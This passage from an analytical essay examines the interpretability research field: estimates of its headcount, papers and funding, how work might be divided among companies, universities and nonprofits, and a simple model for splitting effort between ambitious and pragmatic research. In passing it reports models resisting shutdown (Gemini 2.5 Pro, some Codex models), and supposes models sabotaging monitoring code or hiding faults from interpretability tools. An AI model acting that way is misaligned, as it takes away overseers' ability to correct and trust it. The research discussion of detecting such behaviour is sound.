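| Extracting latent knowledge | Find what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 9 |
| *Total* | | *140–380* | *58* |

On this reading, the ambitious group is somewhat larger, but sparse coding could go in either one. Its researchers have the ambitious aim of finding a principled way to break activations into basic parts, while Arb Research gives it the pragmatic purpose of identifying deception and other misbehaviour. The 44 works include a study of whether SAEs find a network's true units and others that use SAEs to steer models or make them forget information.

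If sparse coding moves to the pragmatic group, the totals become 131–340 for ambitious work and 190–480 for pragmatic work. The ambitious share, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, falls from 54% to 41%. The listed works change from 112 ambitious and 58 pragmatic to 68 ambitious and 102 pragmatic. Someone could therefore argue that the field neglects either goal by choosing how to label sparse coding.

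The ranges are so wide that either group could be the larger one, even before any agenda is moved between them. With sparse coding in the ambitious group, the ambitious share could be anywhere from 32%, if every ambitious agenda is at the bottom of its range and every pragmatic one at the top, to 76% in the opposite case.

Some agendas fit neither group. Data attribution, with 30–60 FTEs, traces a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it, which could help researchers debug a model or build a theory of learning. A leftover category called "other interpretability" has another 30–60 FTEs. If both counted as pragmatic, the pragmatic total would be 200–500, enough to exceed the ambitious total without moving sparse coding.

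The totals also count some people more than once. Neel Nanda is listed under four of the six pragmatic agendas, Jack Lindsey under two pragmatic agendas and sparse coding, and Atticus Geiger under two ambitious agendas. Arb Research warns that people can appear in several places but doesn't explain how it divided their time. One post on uses for deception probes is listed under three pragmatic agendas.

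Double counting may help explain why the two headcounts are so far apart. The 12 agendas together have 321–820 FTEs. The midpoint, about 570, is more than four times McAleese's 122 for interpretability and nearly as many as McAleese found in all of technical AI safety. Goodfire's Eric Ho guesses fewer than 150, which is much closer to McAleese's figure. However, Arb Research includes far more academic work, so some of the difference is probably real.

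Arb Research acknowledges that its figures are rough. Its team spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and asked 50 researchers for a quick check. The entry for pragmatic interpretability has the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs and the same ten names as "other interpretability", which suggests that nobody estimated the two agendas separately. The names include Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is a full-time interpretability researcher.

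Counting authors doesn't produce a better estimate. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a web version of the entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists three works with 47 different authors. Of these, 35 wrote the paper on Anthropic's auditing game. One of them is Chris Olah, whom Arb Research also lists under reverse engineering. If each of the 35 spent three months on the project, it took fewer than nine FTEs.

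### Counting papers

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) counts papers on the preprint server arXiv whose titles or abstracts contain terms related to mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing. The count rose from 69 in 2021 to 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025, a more than ninefold increase in four years. At McAleese's growth rate, the number of people in technical AI safety would have little more than doubled over the same period.

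The difference may have arisen because researchers outside safety organisations have taken up the subject, because each person is writing more, or because authors now use the terms for work they would once have described differently. A paper count can't distinguish these explanations, so the rise in papers is good evidence of growing interest but not of how many people the field has gained.

The choice of search terms matters even more than the choice of year. An earlier version of the same count included the word "interpretability" by itself and found several times as many papers, because the word matched many general machine learning papers. An even wider search by Suh and colleagues found more than 18,000. A search also can't separate the two goals, because a paper on probing may describe a misuse monitor for a product or investigate how a model represents grammar.

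Paper counts probably overstate the amount of ambitious work relative to pragmatic work. Arb Research lists one work for every 3 to 6 FTEs in reverse engineering, but only one for every 10 to 20 in pragmatic interpretability. Its lists are incomplete, so these ratios don't measure productivity. But a company team that builds a monitor or investigates a new model may have nothing to publish, whereas an explanation of a circuit has little use until other researchers can read it.

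### Following the grants

*A genealogy of AI safety* also adds up 79 grants and public programmes worth $763.6 million and classifies only $1.04 million of this as interpretability funding. It compares the field's papers with its funding and finds that interpretability receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its grants.

The $1.04 million figure is far too low. Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant to Timaeus alone exceeded it, and the US National Science Foundation's award for the National Deep Inference Fabric was almost nine times that figure. The main problem is that the database gives each grant a single subject, while grants usually go to organisations or broad programmes. Field-building, which includes fellowships and large government programmes, accounts for $326.1 million, and another $83.6 million has no specific subject. The $1.04 million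 excludes any interpretability research funded within those sums. The factor of 37 therefore reflects how the database labels grants more than how funders treat the field.

The acknowledgements at the end of a paper are a better guide to who paid for a particular project. Haklay and colleagues, whose 2026 paper tests AI agents that explain circuits, thank nine sources of support:

| Kind of money | Sources |
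|---|---|
| Public | Israel Science Foundation; European Research Council (ERC); a US Army Research Laboratory grant; DARPA; an Israeli state scholarship; a US National Science Foundation fellowship |
| Corporate | Hyundai Motor Company; the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint venture of a university and a company |
| Philanthropic | Coefficient Giving |

Most of the project's listed funding sources are public, but Coefficient Giving supported four of the eight authors. The acknowledgements give no amounts, so Coefficient Giving's share of the cost could be anything from small to dominant. They also leave out whatever the authors' universities paid towards salaries and equipment.

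The grants' names do not show whether the money paid for ambitious or pragmatic work. The ERC grant is for a project on controlling language models, which sounds pragmatic, and the DARPA money comes from a programme on mathematical guarantees. The paper is about whether automated explanations of circuits are right, which matters most to ambitious research. The ERC money would therefore count as pragmatic if sorted by the grant's title but as ambitious if sorted by the paper's content.

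Funders also pool money before it reaches a project. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up together. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts the fund's grants as corporate. FAR AI reports several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but the money also pays for workshops and research on adversarial robustness, so most of it may be unrelated to interpretability.

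### Spending by source

No one has published a yearly total for interpretability. The closest figures for each source measure different things over different periods:

| Source | Closest figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | £1.3 billion in 2024 | Google DeepMind's reported spending on everything, without costs such as Gemini's computing power |
| Venture investors | $207 million, August 2024 to February 2026 | Money that Goodfire raised, which it can spend over several years |
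| Philanthropy | About $554 million in 2025 | Gifts from eight funders to all of AI safety |
| US science funding | $9 million over four years | One award, for the National Deep Inference Fabric |
| US defence funding | $18.8 million in fiscal year 2019 | DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which mostly studied explanations for users |
| European science funding | Up to €1.5 million over five years | The limit for a single ERC starting grant |

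Adding these figures together would produce a large and meaningless number. The philanthropic figure, from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, can also count the same money twice, because some funders give to others on the list, which then give it away. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026, which total about $1.8 billion, are even less certain. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, comes from doubling the increase in its reported total over the first half of the year.

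Two totals for the same funder can differ widely and both be correct. *A genealogy of AI safety* records $176.8 million from Open Philanthropy by adding up individual grants, and $304.5 million by adding up the foundation's yearly totals. Promised funding is an even less reliable measure. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, planned to give about $160 million but had paid AI safety groups only $18.7 million in named grants when the exchange collapsed in 2022.

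Another way to estimate spending is to multiply the number of researchers by the cost per researcher. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, including computing power, McAleese's 122 FTEs would cost $61 million a year, and the 570 in the middle of Arb Research's range would cost $285 million. The true figure could be below $61 million or above $285 million, since the cost per person is a guess and varies a great deal between companies and universities.

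Because of that variation, a field's spending can be distributed differently from its people. Suppose companies employ 10 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, including computing power, and universities employ 40 doctoral students who each cost $100,000. The companies have 20% of the people but account for 71% of the spending. If the company researchers all did pragmatic work and the students all did ambitious work, the field would look mostly ambitious by headcount but mostly pragmatic by spending.

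## Dividing the work among companies, universities and nonprofits

Counts of people and money describe who does interpretability research now, not who is best placed to do it. A company team with more computing power and engineers may be better than a university group at every kind of project, yet the field can still gain if the two specialise. Economists explain this with comparative advantage. A group has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than another group would.

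Suppose that in a year a company team can do 6 audits of new models or 3 foundational studies of how networks compute, while a university group can do 1 audit or 2 studies. The company can do more of either, but it gives up two audits for each study, while the university gives up only half an audit. The university therefore has a comparative advantage in studies, and the company has one in audits.

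| Plan | Company | University | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits its time equally | 3 audits, 1.5 studies | 0.5 audits, 1 study | 3.5 audits, 2.5 studies |
| The university does only studies | 5 audits, 0.5 studies | 2 studies | 5 audits, 2.5 studies |

Under the second plan, the company spends a sixth of its year on the missing half study and the rest on audits. The field gets 1.5 more audits and loses no studies. This gain depends on both sides sharing their results, researchers staying where they are, and each side knowing how long its work takes.

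### Sharing results

If the company does only audits and the university does only studies, everyone else depends more on what the company publishes. Suppose the company publishes only one audit in ten. Outsiders then see 0.5 audits a year if the two institutions specialise, but 0.8 if both split their time between audits and studies, because the university publishes the half audit it does each year.

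Companies have good reasons to keep audits private. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recalls an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI. According to that report, researchers found it harder to publish work that could reveal a commercially valuable technique or expose a weakness in a product. Audits are meant to expose such weaknesses. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing, and its interpretability team has since released more free tools and a frank account of its own failures, but outsiders can't tell what the team has held back.

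*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with at least one industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, but that such papers now document their methods better. The share could be falling because companies publish less or because academics publish more. It also excludes what companies post on their own sites. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic included minor findings in its *Circuits Updates* that the team was unlikely ever to turn into papers, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

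A company that publishes selectively can influence what outsiders study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) estimates that a company's paper on generative AI has about a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with at most about 2% for an academic paper on a similar topic. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different approaches, but thought the field would benefit only if both kept publishing.

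### Moving from universities to companies

The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need* summarises a 2026 study in which Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Inflation-adjusted earnings for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

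Universities tend to lose the AI researchers who are most successful by academic standards. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to leave. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), a study of 150,000 computer scientists, finds that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university post.

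In the invented example, if everyone in the university group joined the company and became as productive as its existing staff, they could together produce 2.5 studies and 7 audits, instead of 5. This calculation assumes that the company still wants 2.5 studies and that people outside the company can read them. Researchers in the study by Akcigit and colleagues who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, on average, and took out far more patents. They may have done as much research, but they shared less of it openly.

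Companies can also change what they want from the scientists they hire. A former Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Some of those people then left. A quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, so expertise can spread between competing companies even when those companies don't publish their research.

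When researchers leave, universities lose teachers and critics as well as papers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that the loss of researchers threatens curiosity-driven research and independent criticism of technology companies. The example leaves out both. The figures on movement cover AI research in general, and the two American studies end before most of the growth in interpretability, so they show how strongly industry attracts AI researchers but not how many interpretability researchers have moved there.

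### Mentoring schemes

Mentoring lets people in companies and universities work together without changing jobs. The fellowship programme MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent groups. For its ten-week programme in autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. The mentor's employer contributes some of the mentor's time, and philanthropists pay the other costs.

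One pair of fellows, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, worked with Google DeepMind's interpretability team on how to stop a model from learning a misleading cue during fine-tuning when every training example contains the cue and developers can't remove it. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they tried several methods that failed before they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

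These schemes also help companies recruit. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that he has mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and that seven people from his programme now do interpretability research at leading AI companies. One of them, Arthur Conmy, leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind. But many fellows go elsewhere. MATS says its former fellows co-founded organisations including Timaeus and Simplex, which both do ambitious theoretical work.

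MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. This doesn't show how much the programme changed their careers, since people who apply for a safety fellowship already want to work in the field. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

### Knowing the costs

Research groups often don't know how much they could produce if they chose different work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team admits to "significant tactical errors" in its year of research on sparse autoencoders. The team had excellent equipment and long experience but still misjudged what the work would yield. Foundational studies are even harder to plan because nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed.

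The specialised plan can still be best if the estimates of how many audits each study displaces are somewhat wrong. Suppose simple methods let the university group do 2 audits a year instead of 1. It would then give up one audit for each study, while the company would give up two, so the university should still do the studies. If the university could do 4 audits a year, both would give up two audits per study and specialising would gain nothing. Above 4, the university should do the audits, even though the company could do more of them.

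The Becker Friedman Institute's summary says that the need for huge datasets and specialised hardware has moved comparative advantage away from universities. That is true of training the largest models, but even a group that is worse at everything usually has a comparative advantage in something. A university that can't compete in training those models therefore needs to find the work where its lack of hardware matters least.

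### Company audits and university science

Many people would divide interpretability work so that companies audit their new models and universities do long-term science. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects formal "brain scans" to become a key part of how the company tests and releases its most capable models. He calls interpretability "a natural fit for academic and independent researchers" because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little computing power. *Bridging Boundaries* (2025), a guide to research partnerships in trust and safety, similarly credits academics in that field with longer time horizons, and companies with speed, scale and the chance to test ideas in real use.

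David Bau of Northeastern University replied to the Google DeepMind team with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which defends long-term science. He compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600. Craftsmen were already making spectacle lenses when Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope that magnified twenty times. The Venetian senators doubled Galileo's salary because the telescope let them spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants researchers to use AI in the same spirit, to ask what thinking and belief are.

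A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to inform the scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised argument supports patient work on an important question better than it supports exploration without one. It also relies on a single success, chosen with hindsight, so it can't show how often such work succeeds.

Bau's own lab doesn't fit the proposed division, because it also works on detecting deception, which he considers the most pragmatic kind of interpretability. He thinks a third kind, which helps people learn what AI systems know, is the most important and that the field does too little of it.

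The Google DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges more researchers "both in industry and academia" to take up pragmatic work. It argues that simple techniques may help outsiders even more, because such techniques need less computing power and engineering. New problems also appear so quickly that often nobody has properly tried the standard methods on them. If this is right, universities can do more audits than the example assumes, and there is less reason to limit them to foundational studies. However, the team's examples of successful outside work include several projects by MATS fellows it supervised, so they don't show how well a university group would do without a company mentor.

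Some ambitious work also belongs in companies. Gao and colleagues did their research on weight-sparse models at OpenAI and call it "a very ambitious bet". OpenAI presented the results to the public in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Companies can better afford this approach than universities can, because it requires training new models from scratch, which becomes expensive as the models grow. Other ambitious projects would suit a university. For example, one commenter on Gao's essay proposed a lab that would fully explain one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four.

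*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* suggests another division. Christopher Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for when those tests stopped working. Under this plan, a company would do both the urgent and the long-term work, but people who don't study models' internals would do most of its current audits.

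Dividing projects by what they need makes more sense than dividing them by whether they are ambitious or pragmatic. Only the company developing a model, or someone it gives access to, can audit the model before release. Any group with modest hardware can test a probe on a small open-weight model. Researchers working on a theory that may take five years to develop need an employer that won't reassign them to fix problems in the next model, and universities are more likely to offer that.

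### Independent checks by nonprofits

Sharkey and colleagues warn that private companies strongly influence interpretability research and might use it to serve their own interests at the expense of safety. A company can't independently check its own claims, and it usually can't look inside a competitor's model. Academics can check companies' claims, but they get little credit for repeating someone else's work, and a doctoral student can't abandon a thesis whenever a new model comes out. A nonprofit has no model to sell and can hire permanent staff to do these checks.

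Palisade, a nonprofit, did such a check in 2025 when it followed up the Google DeepMind team's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted shutdown out of confusion. Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even when the prompt was clear. Confusion may still explain Gemini's behaviour, but clearer instructions don't solve the problem for every model. Palisade could show what the Codex models did, but because they are closed, neither it nor the Google team could examine their activations to find out why. The Google team could only speculate that models trained for coding treat the shutdown script as a puzzle.

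According to *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), Transluce audits leading AI systems under contracts with AI companies and governments. It is also one of the four outside assessors working inside OpenAI. This closer access may let Transluce investigate causes that Palisade couldn't, but an auditor that needs a company's contracts and permission has a reason not to offend it.

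Bau and colleagues, who include a co-founder of Transluce, want the US government to develop a technical standard for access to closed models. The standard would be based on how the National Deep Inference Fabric runs outside researchers' experiments without releasing the weights. If companies opened such a system to any qualified researcher, a nonprofit could check a claim about a model's internals without first winning a contract from the model's developer.

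## How the field's effort should be split

Deciding which institution should do each project doesn't settle how many people should do each kind of work. People who argue about this often confuse three questions: how the whole field should split its effort, what the next researcher should do, and whether a line of research should stop.

Suppose 80 of a field's 100 researchers trace circuits and 20 build monitoring tools, when the best split would be 60 and 40. The next researcher should build tools, but 60 people should still trace circuits.

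*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mainly addresses what an additional researcher should work on. Nanda and colleagues call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and say they aren't asking anyone to end it. They also think some of the field should ideally do curiosity-driven work, though their own team disagrees about how much. A reader could therefore accept their advice and still want most of the field to do ambitious work. One commenter on the post came closer to rejecting the whole line of research, calling its disappointments "entirely foreseeable". Years earlier, this commenter had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety.

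### A simple model

Let *x* be the share of the field's effort that goes to ambitious work, so that 1 − *x* goes to pragmatic work. Suppose returns diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort adds the same value. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The total value is

*a*·ln(*x*) + *b*·ln(1 − *x*)

Here *a* is the chance that ambitious work pays off multiplied by the size of the payoff, and *b* is the same for pragmatic work. A little extra effort is worth *a*/*x* in ambitious work and *b*/(1 − *x*) in pragmatic work. If one of these is larger, moving effort there increases the total, so the best split makes them equal:

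*x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The table gives three cases with invented numbers. In each, pragmatic work has a 50% chance of a payoff of 1, so *b* is 0.5.

| Chance that ambitious work pays off | Size of its payoff | *a* | Best ambitious share, diminishing returns | Best ambitious share, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 50% | Any share is equally good |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 17% | 0% |
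| 1% | 100 | 1 | 67% | 100% |

If returns are constant, the hundredth researcher adds as much as the first, so everyone should join the more valuable line of research. The case for splitting effort therefore depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. They probably diminish, because people tend to solve the easiest problems first, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly in interpretability.

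The formula can never justify stopping a line of research, but only because ln(*x*) falls without limit as *x* approaches zero. If each line already has a stock of finished work worth a quarter of the effort now being divided, the two terms become ln(*x* + 0.25) and ln(1 − *x* + 0.25). In the 1% case with a payoff of 10, the best ambitious share drops from 17% to zero. In the 5% case it stays at 50%. Whether to stop a line therefore depends partly on how useful its past results will remain without new ones.

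In the model, the two kinds of work are also independent. In practice, people who learned to work with activations on ambitious projects later used those skills on pragmatic ones, such as steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. So *a* should include some of the value of pragmatic work.

### The odds of full understanding

People disagree most openly about how likely interpretability is to succeed. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track towards a tool that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Three months later, Nanda no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably in time.

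Even tiny networks have been hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. One team proposed an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them. Each team built on the last, but the work took about two years for networks far simpler than any commercial model, so success with large models looks unlikely unless methods become much faster.

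Expert opinion on these odds has also changed quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide for general readers, describes excitement in 2023, confusion by 2024 and 2025, and then new excitement about several methods. One of these, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction in a model's activations that most pushes the model towards producing a given word. When researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens found "France" in the activations, which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, Claude gave China's currency instead.

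That result improves our understanding because it identifies a step in the model's reasoning and shows that the answer depends on it. Activation verbalisers are weaker evidence for the ambitious programme because they are themselves black boxes and don't explain how the model computes anything. Their success raises the expected benefit of pragmatic work more than that of ambitious work.

Two people can also agree about the science and disagree about how much time is left. The 5% in the table could be a 10% chance that ambitious research ever succeeds multiplied by a 50% chance that, if it does, it succeeds before very dangerous systems arrive. Someone who puts the chance of succeeding in time at 10% gets 1%, and the best share of effort for ambitious research falls from 50% to 17%.

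Nanda and colleagues want their research to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results within two to five. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* has a longer horizon and would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". AI labour could shorten those ten years considerably, but it could also speed up the development of the systems people are trying to understand, so it doesn't clearly improve the odds of finishing in time.

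### The value of full understanding

Gao thinks mechanistic understanding is worth attempting, even though it may be impossible, because research should make "big bets with big payoffs." Gao compares it to a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and inspect it. A programmer with a debugger may discover several wrong assumptions at once, instead of printing out a few values on each run and learning a little each time.

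A commenter on the essay adds that partial tools can ultimately achieve less than an understanding of the mechanism, because a model corrected with these tools may learn to hide its faults from them. Someone who understood the mechanism could find out why a fault arose and correct the cause. The commenter also expects this understanding to be harder for a model to evade, though nobody understands the mechanism well enough to test this.

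Pragmatists reply that most of the value comes much earlier. In Google DeepMind's companion post on how interpretability could help, the team says that research can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. One use the team proposes is finding out why a model took a harmful action. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. Developers would need to know whether the model was sabotaging the code or was confused, and an explanation of that one action might tell them even if they didn't understand the rest of the network.

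Ruling out danger is harder than explaining one action. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. They recommend ambitious work to anyone who mainly wants a long-term guarantee that a model won't behave harmfully, although they doubt that anyone can prove even a carefully checked explanation is the only correct one. People who want such a guarantee will value full understanding much more than those who mainly want to investigate incidents or catch more problems than they do now.

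Gao also argues that ambitious work has good ways to measure progress. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Such tests let a sponsor adjust funding as results arrive instead of committing to a fixed share for a decade. Nanda and colleagues, disappointed with the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prefer to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks.

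Bau's argument from Galileo's telescope rests on his belief that AI now gives science a second example of thinking, after the human mind, and one that researchers can take apart. If what they learn from it is valuable in itself, ambitious work deserves a larger share of the field's effort even if it never makes AI safer. Nanda and colleagues' main priority is for advanced AI to go well, so they could agree with Bau on every fact and still choose a different split.

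Bau's history also suggests that practical work and curiosity help each other. A Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass in 1608, and Galileo had improved the design within a year. He already had the instrument when he looked at Jupiter, so satisfying his curiosity took little extra effort. This is a better argument for letting many researchers spend some time exploring with existing tools than for funding a few expensive programmes that need ten years to produce anything.

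### Is curiosity-driven work over-supplied?

Nanda and colleagues think the field does too much basic science, and they blame researchers' tastes. If people choose a line of research because they enjoy it, they may keep joining it even when they would be more useful elsewhere. This is plausible, but the team offers no measurements to support it.

Some people leave basic research because they don't enjoy it. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, one researcher admits to disliking work on fundamental methods and preferring to look for flaws in existing interpretability research, though this is only one example.

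Rewards may also discourage basic science. A commenter on the forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy* argues that work with large but diffuse benefits usually attracts too little effort and is "often mostly done as a labor of love". The commenter was discussing whether interpretability helps companies build more capable models, but the point applies more widely. If nobody can trace a later success back to basic research, the people who did that research get little credit. Their enjoyment of the work may only make up for the missing credit, so the field could have too few basic researchers even if they all love what they do.

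The rough headcount for 2025 puts the ambitious share at 54% or 41%, depending on how work on SAEs is classified. In the model's 5% case, the ideal share is 50%, so which kind of work the next researcher should do depends on that classification. At 54%, an extra researcher is worth about 17% more in pragmatic work, while at 41%, an extra researcher is worth about 44% more in ambitious work. In the 1% case with a payoff of 10, the next researcher should do pragmatic work under either classification.

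Nanda and colleagues also have the impression that most people in the field don't take a pragmatic approach. In the same headcount, 46–59% of people work on pragmatic topics, but only about 8% work on the agenda called "pragmatic interpretability". Neither figure can be used to test this impression, because the headcount groups people by subject, while Nanda and colleagues are describing how researchers choose and check their projects. Someone who studies steering out of curiosity would count as pragmatic by subject but not by approach.

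Gao wrote about ambitious mechanistic interpretability (AMI) partly to show that "reports of AMI's death" were exaggerated, and reverse engineering was still the largest agenda in the 2025 headcount. We can't use the headcount to check Bau's complaint that the field does too little to help people learn from AI, because it has no clear category for such work.

Advice to the next researcher also goes out of date as people follow it. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues looked forward to a time when they would no longer consider the pragmatic approach neglected. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved toward a similar approach. Nobody can say how far the whole field has moved without a newer headcount, but if many other groups have changed too, the same reasoning about neglect could now favour ambitious work.

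### Planning and breakthroughs

Richard Ngo, the commenter who raised the examples of Newton and Darwin, objects to choosing research by its expected impact at all. A researcher who has to explain a project's use before starting will choose projects with foreseeable uses, and one who wants results within ten years will rule out even more projects. In terms of the model, nobody can estimate the payoff of a discovery nobody has imagined, so a planner will probably leave it out.

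Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. He wanted Ngo to acknowledge that many people expect such work to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Ngo then distinguished three kinds of work: scientific research, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence; engineering to make models safer; and work that mainly helps persuade politicians and company leaders. He worried that pragmatic interpretability could drift from engineering into persuasion, but agreed that this work was not a central example of what he was criticising.

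They still disagreed about whether engineering helps on balance. Shah thinks it could backfire but reduces risk overall. Ngo is unsure whether much of it helps or harms. If the same doubt applied to pragmatic interpretability, *b* would be close to zero and nearly all the effort should go to understanding. Few people who work on practical tools would accept that, because these tools already catch attempts at misuse.

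Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce more of the rare, very large successes. But they argue that the hard part is knowing which ideas are great, and that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ones. Their two-week limit on exploration is meant as a checkpoint. A researcher who has made progress or still has new ideas can continue, but should do so deliberately. They allow longer periods for inherently slow research, such as developing new model architectures.

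A short limit still makes researchers drop some good ideas. Suppose, in another invented example, that one idea in 12 is good, and that a good idea shows promise within two weeks 40% of the time and within eight weeks 90% of the time. In 48 weeks, a researcher who drops unpromising ideas after two weeks can test 24 and will find 0.8 good ones on average. A researcher who gives each idea eight weeks can test only 6 and will find 0.45. The quicker researcher does better unless the good ideas that need more than two weeks are worth over 2.4 times as much as those that don't. Ngo in effect believes that they are worth far more.

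### Simple baselines and understanding

Another objection, from Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, concerns how pragmatic researchers judge results. Yogesh points out that researchers who work with a model's internals take on extra burdens but are compared with people who use simpler methods without them. Projects survive if they beat the simpler method, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Yogesh fears that understanding will disappear as a separate goal, and wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

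Yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders fail by both standards. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the explanation may describe reasoning that never took place. The first criticism is a good reason not to call these tools a mechanistic account of the model. But saying they fail in practice is too harsh, since they helped Anthropic trace Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training examples.

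The main reply is that a proxy task can test understanding. Nanda and colleagues describe a project in which Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason at length. The two models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered. The ordinary model could also reconsider fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers therefore guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to reconsider.

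To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nanda and colleagues consider comparisons with rival methods less important for this project, because its contribution was an explanation, which the experiment tested directly.

Orgad and colleagues also use more than one standard. Besides comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, they propose tests of whether an explanation is right. For example, someone who claims to have found the part of a model that compares items when sorting a list should be able to make the model swap two chosen items by changing that part. Prompting might produce the same swap, but that wouldn't count against the explanation.

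These replies show that pragmatic standards can accommodate research aimed at understanding, though they don't treat it equally. Nanda and colleagues think interpretability contributes to safety mostly through new methods, which they consider crucial to compare with baselines. They also hold projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the results may not apply to advanced systems. Gao's programme begins with small models, so it would have to meet that standard from the start. Yogesh's worry therefore has some merit, especially if grant officers and reviewers adopt the same rules.

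### Choosing a split without good numbers

No major funder appears to have published a target split between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. Open Philanthropy starred research areas to guide applicants, but did not specify how much of the field should work on each. Orgad and colleagues don't give a share either. They tell Bau that they don't object to curiosity-driven research and only want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible. A funder who agrees with them may still not know how to choose between two good proposals.

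Barez and colleagues want anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability to first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources. They give no such estimate themselves, but they point out that some methods require a lot of compute. Training the tools used to trace circuits across the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model, for example, can take thousands of GPU-hours. Their alternatives include behavioural tests and better safety training, so how much to invest in ambitious interpretability depends partly on how well those work.

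A split between only two kinds of work leaves out a neighbouring field, the mathematical theory of learning, where some of the effort might do more good. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science" and argues that a mathematical theory could make its core assumptions precise. Such a theory might also explain why particular mechanisms form during training, which interpretability researchers have studied less than the mechanisms themselves.

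A funder who finds a 5% and a 1% chance of success equally plausible can use the average, 3%, in the model. The best share for ambitious work is then about 38% if the payoff is 10. If the funder also thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the payoff would be 100, the best share rises to about 53%. Ambitious work should then get the majority because of a possibility that hardly anyone can estimate.

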